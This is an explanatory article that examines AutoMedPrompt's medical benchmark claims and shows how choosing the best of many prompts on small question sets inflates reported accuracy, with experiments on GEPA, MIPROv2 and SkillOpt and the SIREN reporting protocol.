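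It is also unclear which version of Llama 3 Wu and colleagues used. They describe a family with a context window of 128,000 tokens and a 405-billion-parameter version, both of which Meta introduced with Llama 3.1. Christophe and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.6% on MedQA and 76.6% on PubMedQA. If AutoMedPrompt used this model, a different zero-shot setup would have produced nearly half of the 11-point PubMedQA gain without any prompt search.

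Scores differ even more when the questions also change. *MedQA* (2026), a ranking of 95 models by the language-model testing company Vals AI, lists Llama 3.1 70B at 84.8%. Vals AI used 2,000 questions from across the dataset, so many must come from outside the official test set. The three groups' unoptimised scores for 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on MedQA span almost 10 points, about four times AutoMedPrompt's gain.

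### Comparisons with other models

According to the abstract, AutoMedPrompt surpasses "proprietary models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, and Med-PaLM 2", the last being Google's specialist medical model. It surpasses all three only on PubMedQA. On MedQA, AutoMedPrompt scores 77.7%, compared with 81.7% for GPT-4 and 85.4% for Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4 reaches 90.2% with Medprompt, a method that adds similar solved questions to the prompt and combines several answers. On NephSAP, AutoMedPrompt leads GPT-4 by 0.2 points, or one question.

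The record on PubMedQA was almost as narrow. AutoMedPrompt scored 82.6% and GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 82.0%, a difference of three questions in 500. No paired test could make this lead convincing. Even if the two systems disagreed on only three questions and AutoMedPrompt got all three right, two equally accurate systems would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time. They surely disagreed on more questions than that, which makes the evidence weaker still.

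They may not even have answered the same questions. Wu and colleagues say they selected their 500 PubMedQA test questions at random, and they seem to have copied several rival scores from elsewhere. The figures for Medprompt, Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 match those on PubMedQA's official leaderboard to the decimal. Other rivals they ran themselves, including Meditron. Their table doesn't mark which scores came from where, and some of them disagree with other measurements:

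| Model | Question set | Accuracy in the AutoMedPrompt paper (%) | Accuracy elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | NephSAP | 63.6 | 73.3 (the same group's 2023 study) |
| Claude 3 | PubMedQA | 74.9 | 79.7 (PubMedQA leaderboard) |
| Meditron 70B | PubMedQA | 80.0 | 81.6 (PubMedQA leaderboard) |
| Llama 3 70B, zero-shot | MedQA | 75.2 | 78.9 (Christophe and colleagues) |
| Llama 3 70B, zero-shot | PubMedQA | 71.6 | 71.8 (Christophe and colleagues) |

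All five scores are lower in the AutoMedPrompt paper, though the last pair differ by a single question. Stricter answer scripts and plainer prompts could explain the lower scores without bad faith, but the lower scores make the rivals look weaker.

GPT-4's NephSAP score is the hardest to explain. In 2023, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 629 of all 858 questions correctly, or 73.3%. The AutoMedPrompt paper gives it 63.6% on a test set of 500, which is 318 questions. If both figures described the same performance, GPT-4 would have answered 311 of the other 358 questions correctly, or 87%. A random split would almost never produce such a gap, so the model version, the prompt or the scoring must have changed. Claude's score also drops, from 54.4% for Claude 2 in 2023 to 40.8% for its successor, Claude 3 Opus, in the later paper. AutoMedPrompt's own NephSAP score is more than nine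 points below GPT-4's 2023 score.

Published scores are also hard to compare because MedQA has versions with four and five answer options. *MEDITRON-70B* reports that its model scored 59.8% on the four-option version and 52.0% on the five-option version. Wu and colleagues used four options, so a rival tested on five would look about eight points worse because of the format alone.

### The 2026 version and current scores

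The work reappeared in 2026 as *Self-Improving Clinical Reasoning via Textual Gradients*. The abstract is almost word for word the same, with the same method name, AutoMedPrompt, and the same three accuracies. It still describes 82.6% on PubMedQA as a new record.

This version was a poster at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, not a main conference paper. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists it as one of 75 posters among 110 papers. ICLR (2026) describes the workshop's subject as AI systems that improve themselves, for example by rewriting their own code or prompts. The new title fits that subject better than the method does, because an OpenAI model rewrites the prompt and Llama 3 only answers questions. ICLR's listing has no reviews, and acceptance at a workshop adds little to the evidence without new experiments.

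Newer models score much higher on MedQA than AutoMedPrompt did. By April 2026, Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because almost all recent ones scored above 95%. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (October 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 1,233 of 1,273 questions (96.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1,232, both on a low reasoning setting. These were presumably the MedQA test questions, since the number matches. The newer models therefore scored about 19 points above AutoMedPrompt, compared with the 2.5 points gained by changing the prompt. Prompt optimisers now need to be tested on harder questions to show any benefit. Warner and colleagues found that models averaged only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions.

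Medprompt's 82.0% still tops the official PubMedQA leaderboard because the leaderboard has no entry after April 2024 and doesn't include AutoMedPrompt. But much stronger models have not raised the score. In *Jev in Medicine*, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol scored 78.2%, with a 95% interval from 74.4% to 81.6%. That is lower than the score of the optimised Llama 3, a far weaker model on almost any other measure, although the two intervals overlap.

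A likely reason is that PubMedQA scores depend on matching the labellers' habits as well as understanding the research. Only 11% of the labels are "maybe", so a model that often answers "maybe" when a study is small or its results are mixed will lose marks, even if a statistician would agree with it. The optimised PubMedQA prompt includes the instruction to "maintain assertiveness", which could have pushed Llama 3 towards "yes" and "no". If so, much of the 11-point gain came from matching how the labellers treat uncertain findings, and it might not carry over to a doctor's questions about new research. Counting how often Llama 3 answered "maybe" before and after optimisation would be an easy check, but Wu and colleagues don't report those counts.

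## Why the best of many scores is too high

AutoMedPrompt's winning prompts probably scored several points too high on the 50 selection questions, even if nobody made a mistake. The excess depends on how many prompts the program scored, how many questions it used and how often the prompts produced different answers.

### The highest of ten scores

A prompt's selection score is its true accuracy plus luck:

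$$\hat{a}_k = a_k + \varepsilon_k.$$

Here $a_k$ is the accuracy that prompt $k$ would have on an endless supply of similar questions, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the error from scoring it on only 50 questions. This error averages zero, so if someone picks a prompt in advance, its score is right on average. But an optimiser picks the prompt after seeing the scores. A high score can come from high accuracy or from good luck, and choosing the highest score favours both.

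Suppose a program scores ten prompts on 50 questions, and all ten have a true accuracy of 75%. Luck alone then decides which prompt scores highest. Each score has a standard error of 6.1 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the error in the winning score is the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution.

The highest of $K$ draws lies below $z$ only if all of them do. That has probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single draw lies below $z$. With $\varphi(z)$ for the height of the normal curve, the highest draw is on average

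$$m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz$$

standard errors above the mean. For ten draws this is 1.54, and $1.54 \times 6.1 \approx 9.4$ points. The best of ten prompts that all deserve 75% therefore scores about 84% on average, and falls back to 75% on new questions.

Many papers approximate $m_K$ by $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, but *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that this works only when $K$ is large.

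| Number of prompts, $K$ | Expected highest draw, $m_K$ | Shortcut, $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

The shortcut estimates the value that one draw in $K$ should exceed, using $e^{-z^2/2}$ as a rough chance of exceeding $z$. For ten draws it gives 2.15, but the real chance of exceeding 2.15 is about 1.6%, not 10%. The error shrinks slowly as $K$ grows, and the shortcut is still about 15% too high for 1,000 prompts. Giummarra and colleagues used it for 20 candidates on 50 questions and got an excess of 8.3 points, while their simulation gave a median of 6.2. The exact value for 20 draws, 1.87, would have given 6.3.

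The table also shows that the excess grows slowly as more prompts are tried. Going from 10 prompts to 100 raises it by about 60%, from 9.4 points to 15. Adding questions reduces the excess. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows that the winner's number of lucky right answers grows with the square root of the number of questions. In the example, going from 50 questions to 200 doubles the winner's lucky answers from about 4.7 to 9.4, but lowers the excess from 9.4 points to 4.7.

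The effect doesn't require a normal curve, independent errors or equally good prompts. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for business decisions, where a company that always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $w$ be the winner and $b$ the prompt with the highest true accuracy. The winner's score is at least as high as $b$'s, and its true accuracy is no higher than $b$'s. Therefore

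$$\hat{a}_w - a_w \ \ge\ \hat{a}_b - a_b.$$

The right-hand side is $b$'s luck, which averages zero because $b$ is the best prompt whatever the scores turn out to be. So the winner's luck must average zero or more.

### Prompts that answer the same questions

The 84% figure is too high for a real search because the ten errors are not independent. All the prompts are tested on the same 50 questions, so an easy set raises every score. Choosing the highest score inflates the result only through luck that differs between prompts, which comes from questions that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong.

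Two independent prompts with 75% accuracy would disagree in this way on 37.5% of the questions. Ten rewrites of one instruction probably disagree much less. Suppose any two of them disagree on 10% of the questions, or five out of 50. For equally accurate prompts, the per-question variance of the difference between them is then 0.10. Each prompt contributes half of that variance, so the luck belonging to one prompt alone has a standard error of

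$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{2 \times 50}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points. Multiplying by 1.54 gives an excess of about 5 points, so the winner should score about 80%. A starting prompt of the same quality would score 75% on average, and the program would report a gain of 5 points that does not exist.

The luck that all ten prompts share remains. It has a standard error of about 5 points, so the winner could well score 75% if the questions happened to be hard, or 85% if they happened to be easy. But this error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so it makes the score less precise without biasing it.

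The variance of 0.10 is an assumption, but it falls within the range of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 that Hu and Tang found when they compared rewrites with the prompt they came from. Variances in that range give an excess of 2.7 to 6.9 points for ten equally good prompts on 50 questions. Prompts that tell the model to work in different ways could produce differing answers more often, as MedGemma's did on 30% of the questions.

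### A better prompt and a believable score

The winning score is inflated most, on average, when all ten prompts are equally good. De la Pena and colleagues prove that real differences between candidates can only reduce the average excess, because part of the winner's lead then comes from being a better prompt. Real differences also allow the search to find a better prompt, though the score it reports for that prompt may still be too high.

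Smith and Winkler calculated both effects for three options with equally spaced true values, and corrected some of their 2006 figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). If the true values are one standard error apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. Its estimate is too high by an average of 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. With the example's standard error of 3.2 points, this would describe prompts with true accuracies of about 72%, 75% and 78%. The program would usually pick the best prompt, but the chosen prompt's score would be 1.7 points too high on average. At twice that spacing, the program would pick the best prompt 92% of the time, and the score would still be 0.7 points too high on average.

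A held-out score can be believable even if the optimised prompt is no better than the starting one, as may be true of AutoMedPrompt on NephSAP.

### How much of a winner's lead is real

Hu and Tang's selection model, published in October 2026, separates merit from luck when a program chooses among several rewrites. In each round, a language model writes $K$ rewrites of the current prompt, and the program scores them all on the same $n$ questions. If rewrite $k$ truly changes accuracy by $\Delta_k$, its measured gain is

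$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

The true changes $\Delta_k$ vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$. The term $c$ is the error shared by all the comparisons. For example, if the current prompt was unlucky on these questions, every rewrite looks better than it is. The term $\eta_k$ is the error specific to rewrite $k$, and its standard deviation $e_\eta$ is the 3.2 points from the example.

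The rewrites' scores therefore spread out for two reasons, with variance $s^2$ from merit and $e_\eta^2$ from luck. The share that comes from merit is

$$h = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e_\eta^2}.$$

Hu and Tang estimate the winner's true lead over the average rewrite by multiplying its measured lead by $h$. Animal breeders use the same rule to predict how much of a selected animal's advantage its offspring will inherit. The rule also resembles Smith and Winkler's remedy of pulling every estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) derives an equivalent formula for the excess in a general model of how panels and programs choose among candidates.

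Suppose the ten rewrites' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and any two still disagree on about 10% of the questions. On average, the model gives these results:

| | 50 selection questions | 500 selection questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lead due to merit, $h$ | 47% | 90% |
| Winner's measured lead over the average rewrite | 6.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Part due to merit | 3.2 points | 4.4 points |
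| Part due to luck | 3.5 points | 0.5 points |

With 500 questions, the search finds a better prompt than it does with fewer, but that prompt's lead in the selection scores is smaller. A reader who compared only those scores would prefer the experiment that found the worse prompt.

A program could estimate $h$ from records it already has. It could calculate $e_\eta$ from how often the rewrites' individual answers disagree, then subtract $e_\eta^2$ from the observed variance of the scores to estimate $s^2$. This estimate is rough when each round has only a few rewrites. AutoMedPrompt produces one rewrite at a time, so it has no spread within a round to measure.

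### Accepting only apparent improvements

Writing one candidate per round has the same problem, because the program keeps only the rewrites that appear to help. Suppose a rewrite and the current prompt disagree on about 10% of the questions. On 50 questions, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the rewrite truly lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, its measured change is right on average, but the program accepts it only when chance raises the measurement by more than 4.5 points, which happens about 16% of the time.

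Hu and Tang calculate that chance then raises the score of an accepted rewrite by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 6.8 points. The program therefore records an average gain of 2.3 points for a rewrite that is actually 4.5 points worse.

If most rewrites clearly improved the prompt, the program would accept nearly all of them and this filter would add little bias. When most rewrites are harmful, the few that pass are mainly those that scored well by chance. This may be the usual case, since most rewrites after the first lowered accuracy in Hu and Tang's experiments.

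The obvious response is to demand a larger gain. For one rewrite per round, the best threshold in Hu and Tang's model is

$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $e$ is the standard error of the measured gain. If the average rewrite loses 2 points, true changes have a standard deviation of 3 points and $e$ is 4.5 points, the threshold is about 4.4 points. A rewrite would need three extra right answers out of 50, whereas AutoMedPrompt accepts it for one. But a program doesn't know $\mu$ or $s$ without a separate pilot study, and the threshold is the best choice for a single round only. It ignores how accepting a prompt now affects later rounds.

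### Using the same questions in every round

These calculations assume that the program draws new selection questions for every round, but most optimisers use one set throughout. When the questions are reused, the current prompt's score still includes the luck that helped it get accepted, whereas on new questions the effect of luck would average zero.

Later rewrites may then have to beat a lucky score, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. This would block harmful rewrites as well as real improvements. But a rewrite that changes only a few words may keep most of the answers that were right by luck, and then the inflated score is hardly an obstacle. The model has no term for how much luck carries over to a rewrite, so it can't predict the bias after the first accepted change.

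Testing on new questions in every round would not necessarily produce a better prompt. Hu and Tang consider a search in which every rewrite lowers true accuracy by the same small amount. With new questions each time, a rewrite occasionally passes by luck and is accepted. The next round starts without lock-in, so this can happen again. True accuracy keeps falling, while the log shows a gain for every accepted change.

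Over the whole search, the overstatement is the final prompt's luck on the selection questions minus the starting prompt's luck, because the luck of the prompts in between cancels out. A program that accepts a new prompt only if it scores higher on the same fixed set of questions ends up with the highest-scoring prompt it tried. If AutoMedPrompt had tried ten equally good prompts that disagreed on 10% of the questions, the overstatement would again be about 5 points, even though it wrote them one at a time.

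This still assumes that the errors are due to chance. If the critic is given the selection questions, as AutoMedPrompt's may have been for MedQA and PubMedQA, it can write a prompt tailored to them, and no formula based on random draws gives an upper limit for the overstatement.

### The same error in medical prediction

Medical statisticians dealt with this problem two decades earlier, in attempts to recognise cancer from the activity of thousands of genes. One widely used data set contained measurements of 2,000 genes in each of 62 colon samples, 40 of them from tumours. Researchers picked a few genes that separated the two groups well and built a prediction rule from them. They tested the rule by cross-validation, which means setting some samples aside, fitting the rule to the rest, predicting the ones set aside, and repeating until every sample has been predicted. But they had used all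 62 samples to pick the genes, so the samples they set aside had already influenced the rule.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured how much selection bias lowers the apparent error. A rule based on three genes seemed to be wrong only 6.5% of the time. When they selected the genes again in each round, without using the samples set aside for testing, the error was about 15%. They then shuffled the labels at random, so no gene carried information about cancer. The usual method still found sets of 128 genes with an apparent error close to zero, while the corrected methods gave an error of 40% to 45%, close to guessing.

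Searching over settings causes the same problem as searching over genes. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated 40 patients with 6,000 random gene measurements and no real difference between the two groups. They tried many settings for a prediction method and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. The true error was 50%, but the chosen setting's estimated error averaged 37.8% for one method and 41.7% for another. In more than a fifth of the simulated data sets, the estimate was over 20 points too low.

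Varma and Simon explain this with a calculation that doesn't assume scores are normally distributed. If $K$ settings are equally good and each is equally likely to score above or below its true performance, the chance that the highest score is too high is $1 - (1/2)^K$. For ten settings, that is 99.9%.

Their solution, nested cross-validation, sets some patients aside, runs the whole search on the rest, and tests the result on those set aside, then repeats this with different patients. This gave an error of 54.2%, slightly too pessimistic because each search had one patient fewer to learn from. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between cross-validation for choosing a model and cross-validation for assessing it. For a prompt optimiser, nested cross-validation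 would mean running the entire search several times, which takes more computing but shows how much the result varies from one search to the next.

Noise in the selection score can also make the chosen model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a prediction method on 1,000 simulated data sets of 64 examples each. The cross-validated error kept falling as tuning continued, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the tuning had begun to fit chance patterns in the data. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection score is at least as important as lack of bias. One precaution is to decide beforehand what accuracy would be good enough and stop once it is reached, as Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise in *A Methodological Guide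 on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*.

Reusing the test questions causes the same problem one stage later. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to keep held-out data valid when researchers test on it repeatedly and use each result to guide the next attempt. Their paper belongs to a branch of statistics that derives upper limits on how much overfitting such reuse can cause.

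In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) had models complete factual sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was", with about 12 possible prompts for each type of fact. When they chose among the prompts using only five examples, the chosen prompt scored 5 to 7 points below the best one. For most model sizes, it had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. Choosing this way also carried about a 27% chance of an accuracy drop of around 13%. Five examples are far fewer than AutoMedPrompt's 50, so a medical optimiser would probably face better odds.

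The best prompt in this comparison had the highest of about 12 scores. Perez and colleagues seem to have identified it by its accuracy on the same 120 test examples they used to report its score. Part of the gap of 5 to 7 points may therefore again come from the winner's curse, although the comparison with the average prompt doesn't have this problem.

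## Experiments comparing selection scores with held-out scores

Mathematically, a winning score tends to be too high, but the size of the excess depends on how prompts behave in practice. Several groups have measured it by rescoring optimised prompts on questions the search never used. None of these experiments is medical. Their tasks include sorting messages sent to a bank, school maths, law exams, logic puzzles and toxic comments, so the size of the excess may not carry over to MedQA or PubMedQA.

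### Searches checked on 600 held-out questions

Hu and Tang ran the most thorough of these experiments. They pre-registered the main study, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. A small Qwen2.5 model rewrote its own system prompt, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it read four of its mistakes and wrote up to four new versions. The program scored these on the selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current prompt. This is AutoMedPrompt's rule with up to four candidates per round instead of one. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so the model never saw the selection questions while rewriting.

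The three tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer required, from a list of 50 (TREC), identifying which of 77 requests a bank customer is making (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang repeated each search eight times and scored the final prompts on 600 held-out questions. Each cell in the table shows the final prompt's selection score minus its held-out score, followed in brackets by its gain over the starting prompt on the held-out questions.

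| Model and task (all figures in points) | 16 selection questions | 64 selection questions | 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 (+13.7) | 8.0 (+18.5) | 1.4 (+24.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 16.6 (+14.0) | 5.4 (+19.8) | 1.3 (+20.4) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 (−0.6) | 5.3 (0.0) | 2.7 (−0.5) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 (+1.5) | 12.2 (−1.1) | 4.9 (+3.1) |

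The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In the middle column, which is the closest to the 50 questions AutoMedPrompt used, it was 5 to 12 points too high. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the average search while real accuracy fell slightly.

These figures include any good or bad luck that the starting prompt had on the same questions. Subtracting that luck gives the overstatement, which averaged 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256 over the second half of the searches. The selection formula gives a similar figure, 6.8 points, for 80 equally good prompts that disagree on 10% of 64 questions. The match is partly a coincidence, because most of the rewrites were worse than the prompts they came from. If AutoMedPrompt's searches behaved like these, its gains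 on the 50 selection questions were probably 7 or 8 points too large. This does not apply to its published gains, which were measured on held-out questions.

Of the 111 rewrites that the searches accepted with 64 questions, 34 lowered held-out accuracy. In 15 of these 34 cases, the loss was under 1.8 points, which could be noise in the held-out scores.

On TREC, however, the 1.5B model's held-out accuracy rose substantially. It started at 10.5% and gained 24.2 points with 256 selection questions. With 16 questions it still gained 13.7 points, although the gain measured on those 16 questions was much larger. When the starting prompt is weak, even a noisy search can find a better one. Llama 3 70B started at 75.2% on MedQA, so it was more like a model that already has a decent prompt than like the 1.5B model on TREC.

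Hu and Tang also tested their selection model on the first rewrite each search accepted, counting only those accepted in the first round, before the selection questions had influenced any earlier choice. With 16 selection questions, the selection scores overstated the gains from these rewrites by an average of 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the average overstatement was 3.2 points, and the model predicted 3.8. The model was much less accurate on some individual tasks. On Banking77, for example, it predicted 7.0 points, but the overstatement was 12.9. For rewrites accepted later in the search, the overstatement was smaller than the model predicted. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because a later rewrite has to beat a score that is already too high.

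### GEPA, MIPROv2 and good starting prompts

Hu and Tang then ran two published optimisers five times in each setting. The newer Qwen3.5-4B answered questions, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote prompts. The table shows GEPA's results after 1,000 scored answers.

| Task | Selection questions | Gain on selection set | Gain on held-out questions | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 |
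| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 | 5.1 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 | −3.0 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 17.6 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

With 16 questions, GEPA's apparent gain on TREC was roughly double its real gain, and its apparent gain on Banking77 was nearly 19 points when the real gain was about one. Part of the TREC error arose because the starting prompt happened to score about 5.5 points too low on the 16-question sets, which made every later prompt look like a bigger improvement. With 64 questions, apparent gains were 4 to 5 points too high on all three tasks.

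Longer searches increased the overstatement. After 2,250 scored answers, the overstatement with 64 questions had grown to 6.2 points on TREC and 10.0 on Banking77, while the real gains had barely changed. This overstatement affects anyone who runs GEPA and takes the improvement from its log. It doesn't cast doubt on the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, because they measured those on separate test sets.

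A larger selection set makes the score more believable, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better prompt. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16, 64 and 256 questions. With a fixed amount of computation, scoring each candidate on more questions leaves less for writing new prompts. Over the first 1,000 scored answers, GEPA made about 40 rewrite requests with 16 questions but only three to five with 256.

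MIPROv2 provides a cleaner comparison because its candidate instructions were almost the same with 16 questions as with 256, so the main difference was how well it could choose among them. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set gave the better result in all five pairs of runs. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the chosen prompts were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, although their selection scores implied a gain of 5 points. In three of the ten 16-question runs, six to nine candidates tied for first place, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the starting prompt.

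People who use an optimiser on a working system usually have a reasonable prompt already, so Hu and Tang restarted searches from prompts that earlier searches had produced. With 16 selection questions, GEPA's selection score rose by a further 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, while held-out accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.1 points. The simpler search's selection score rose by 14.8 and 11.7 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, selection scores for both programs rose by only 3 to 6 points, and held-out accuracy also rose in every case.

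### Stricter acceptance rules and a 64-question audit

Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for accepting a rewritten prompt. The first required the best rewrite to pass McNemar's test at the 5% level. With 16 questions, this rule accepted only three rewrites in total across 32 searches. It excluded harmful changes, but also most of the available improvement on TREC, where it scored 7.4 points below the ordinary rule with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below with the 7B model.

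The second rule picked the best rewrite on half of the selection questions and accepted it only if it also beat the current prompt on the other half. The third used a pilot study to estimate how often rewrites help, and set the threshold accordingly. With 16 questions, these rules scored on average 1.6 and 2.1 points lower than the ordinary rule. Both differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that either rule helps. With 64 questions, the results were mixed. On TREC, for example, the pilot-based rule scored 1.7 points higher than the ordinary rule with the smaller model and 4 points lower with the larger one.

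The failure is a little surprising, because the pilot-based rule had gained 0.77 points per decision over the ordinary rule when decisions were isolated and each used fresh questions. Lock-in may explain the difference. If the current prompt's score is already inflated, requiring new prompts to beat it by an extra margin may block more real improvements than bad changes. Hu and Tang didn't isolate this cause.

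A small audit worked better, although it only corrects the reported result and doesn't change the prompt. It scores the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 questions that the search never used for selection. This takes 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number a 16-question search already uses to score candidates.

| How the search reports its gain | Average error, 16 selection questions | Typical error, 16 selection questions | Average error, 64 selection questions | Typical error, 64 selection questions |
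|---|---|---|---|---|
| From its own selection scores | +10.8 | 15.5 | +6.1 | 9.0 |
| From a 64-question audit | 0.0 | 5.7 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
| From a 128-question audit | −0.1 | 4.4 | −0.1 | 4.9 |

The audit removes the bias, but a single audit of 64 questions still has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 6 points, more than twice AutoMedPrompt's gains on MedQA and NephSAP. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

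Shrinking each winner's lead according to the estimated share that comes from merit can also correct the reported gain, without extra questions. Across all the searches with 16 questions, this removed nearly all of the average error. In individual settings with the ordinary acceptance rule, however, the corrected gains still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, because the correction doesn't cover luck that all the candidates share.

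### Gains that vanished, reversed or held

Hu and Tang used small models, and an optimiser's selection scores might be less misleading with a stronger model. Giummarra and colleagues tested two larger models that generate reasoning before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt once for each model and task, using Claude Opus 4.8 to write the revisions, and compared the results with those from a one-line prompt.

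The two tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph, and MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. HotpotQA's F1 score measures word overlap with the reference answer, while a script marks MATH-500 answers right or wrong. The held-out sets had 500 questions for HotpotQA and 250 for MATH-500. GEPA chose prompts by a combined score that also rewards correct formatting, so its selection gains and held-out gains are on slightly different scales.

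| Model, task and optimiser | Gain on selection set | Gain on held-out questions | Median gain from luck alone | 95th percentile of gains from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA, GEPA | +1.3 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA, SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500, GEPA | +6.0 | +5.6 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500, SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
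| Qwen, HotpotQA, GEPA | 0 (kept the starting prompt) | 0 | not calculated | not calculated |
| Qwen, HotpotQA, SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 | not calculated | not calculated |
| Qwen, MATH-500, GEPA | +5.1 | +7.6 | not calculated | not calculated |
| Qwen, MATH-500, SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 | not calculated | not calculated |

The last two columns come from a simulation. Giummarra and colleagues took the difference between the chosen prompt and the starting prompt on each selection question, then shifted the differences to average zero. They flipped the signs of these differences at random to create an imaginary candidate with no real advantage. They made as many imaginary candidates as the search had compared, kept the best score, and repeated this 20,000 times.

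Three of the four DeepSeek gains were smaller than the median gain from luck, and none of the three carried over to held-out questions. The fourth, GEPA's gain on maths, was above the 95th percentile of gains from luck and did carry over. GEPA and SkillOpt both gained 6.0 points on MATH-500, but luck was more likely to produce a gain that large for SkillOpt because it compared 20 candidates on 50 questions, while GEPA compared three on 100.

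This is a good record for a simple test, but four cases are far too few to validate it. In the Qwen results, SkillOpt also gained 15.6 points on 100 HotpotQA selection questions, but its advice then made the model 3.2 points worse than the one-line prompt on the held-out set. Luck may not fully explain this reversal. SkillOpt's starting point scored 62.0 on the selection questions, while the one-line prompt scored 82.2 on the held-out ones. That gap is too wide for sampling error to explain, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way, which a simulation of lucky draws can't detect.

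The DeepSeek reversal on HotpotQA has a clearer cause. SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits, an instruction to include attached qualifiers and phrases in answers. This made the answers longer, and F1 penalises words that aren't in the answer key.

GEPA's maths gains remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so they are good evidence that an optimiser can help a strong model. On Qwen, 22 problems went from wrong to right and 3 went from right to wrong, which gives a $z$ of 3.8 in McNemar's test. On DeepSeek, the improvement came mainly from how answers were presented. The new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a specified way, so answers that had nearly matched the key now matched it.

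Each of these results comes from one search. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated the whole Qwen experiment, the optimisers chose different prompts in three of the four cases.

### Reporting the winner or the shortlist

A search can also end with several good candidates, and a researcher then has to decide whose accuracy to report. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a protocol called SIREN for this stage. It needs evaluation questions that the optimiser has not used, and works as follows:

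1. Stop the search and fix a shortlist of candidates.
2. Split the evaluation questions at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. Score every candidate on the second half, and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

No question counts towards both the weights and the score within the same split, so a candidate's luck in the first half does not raise its score in the second. SIREN also calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

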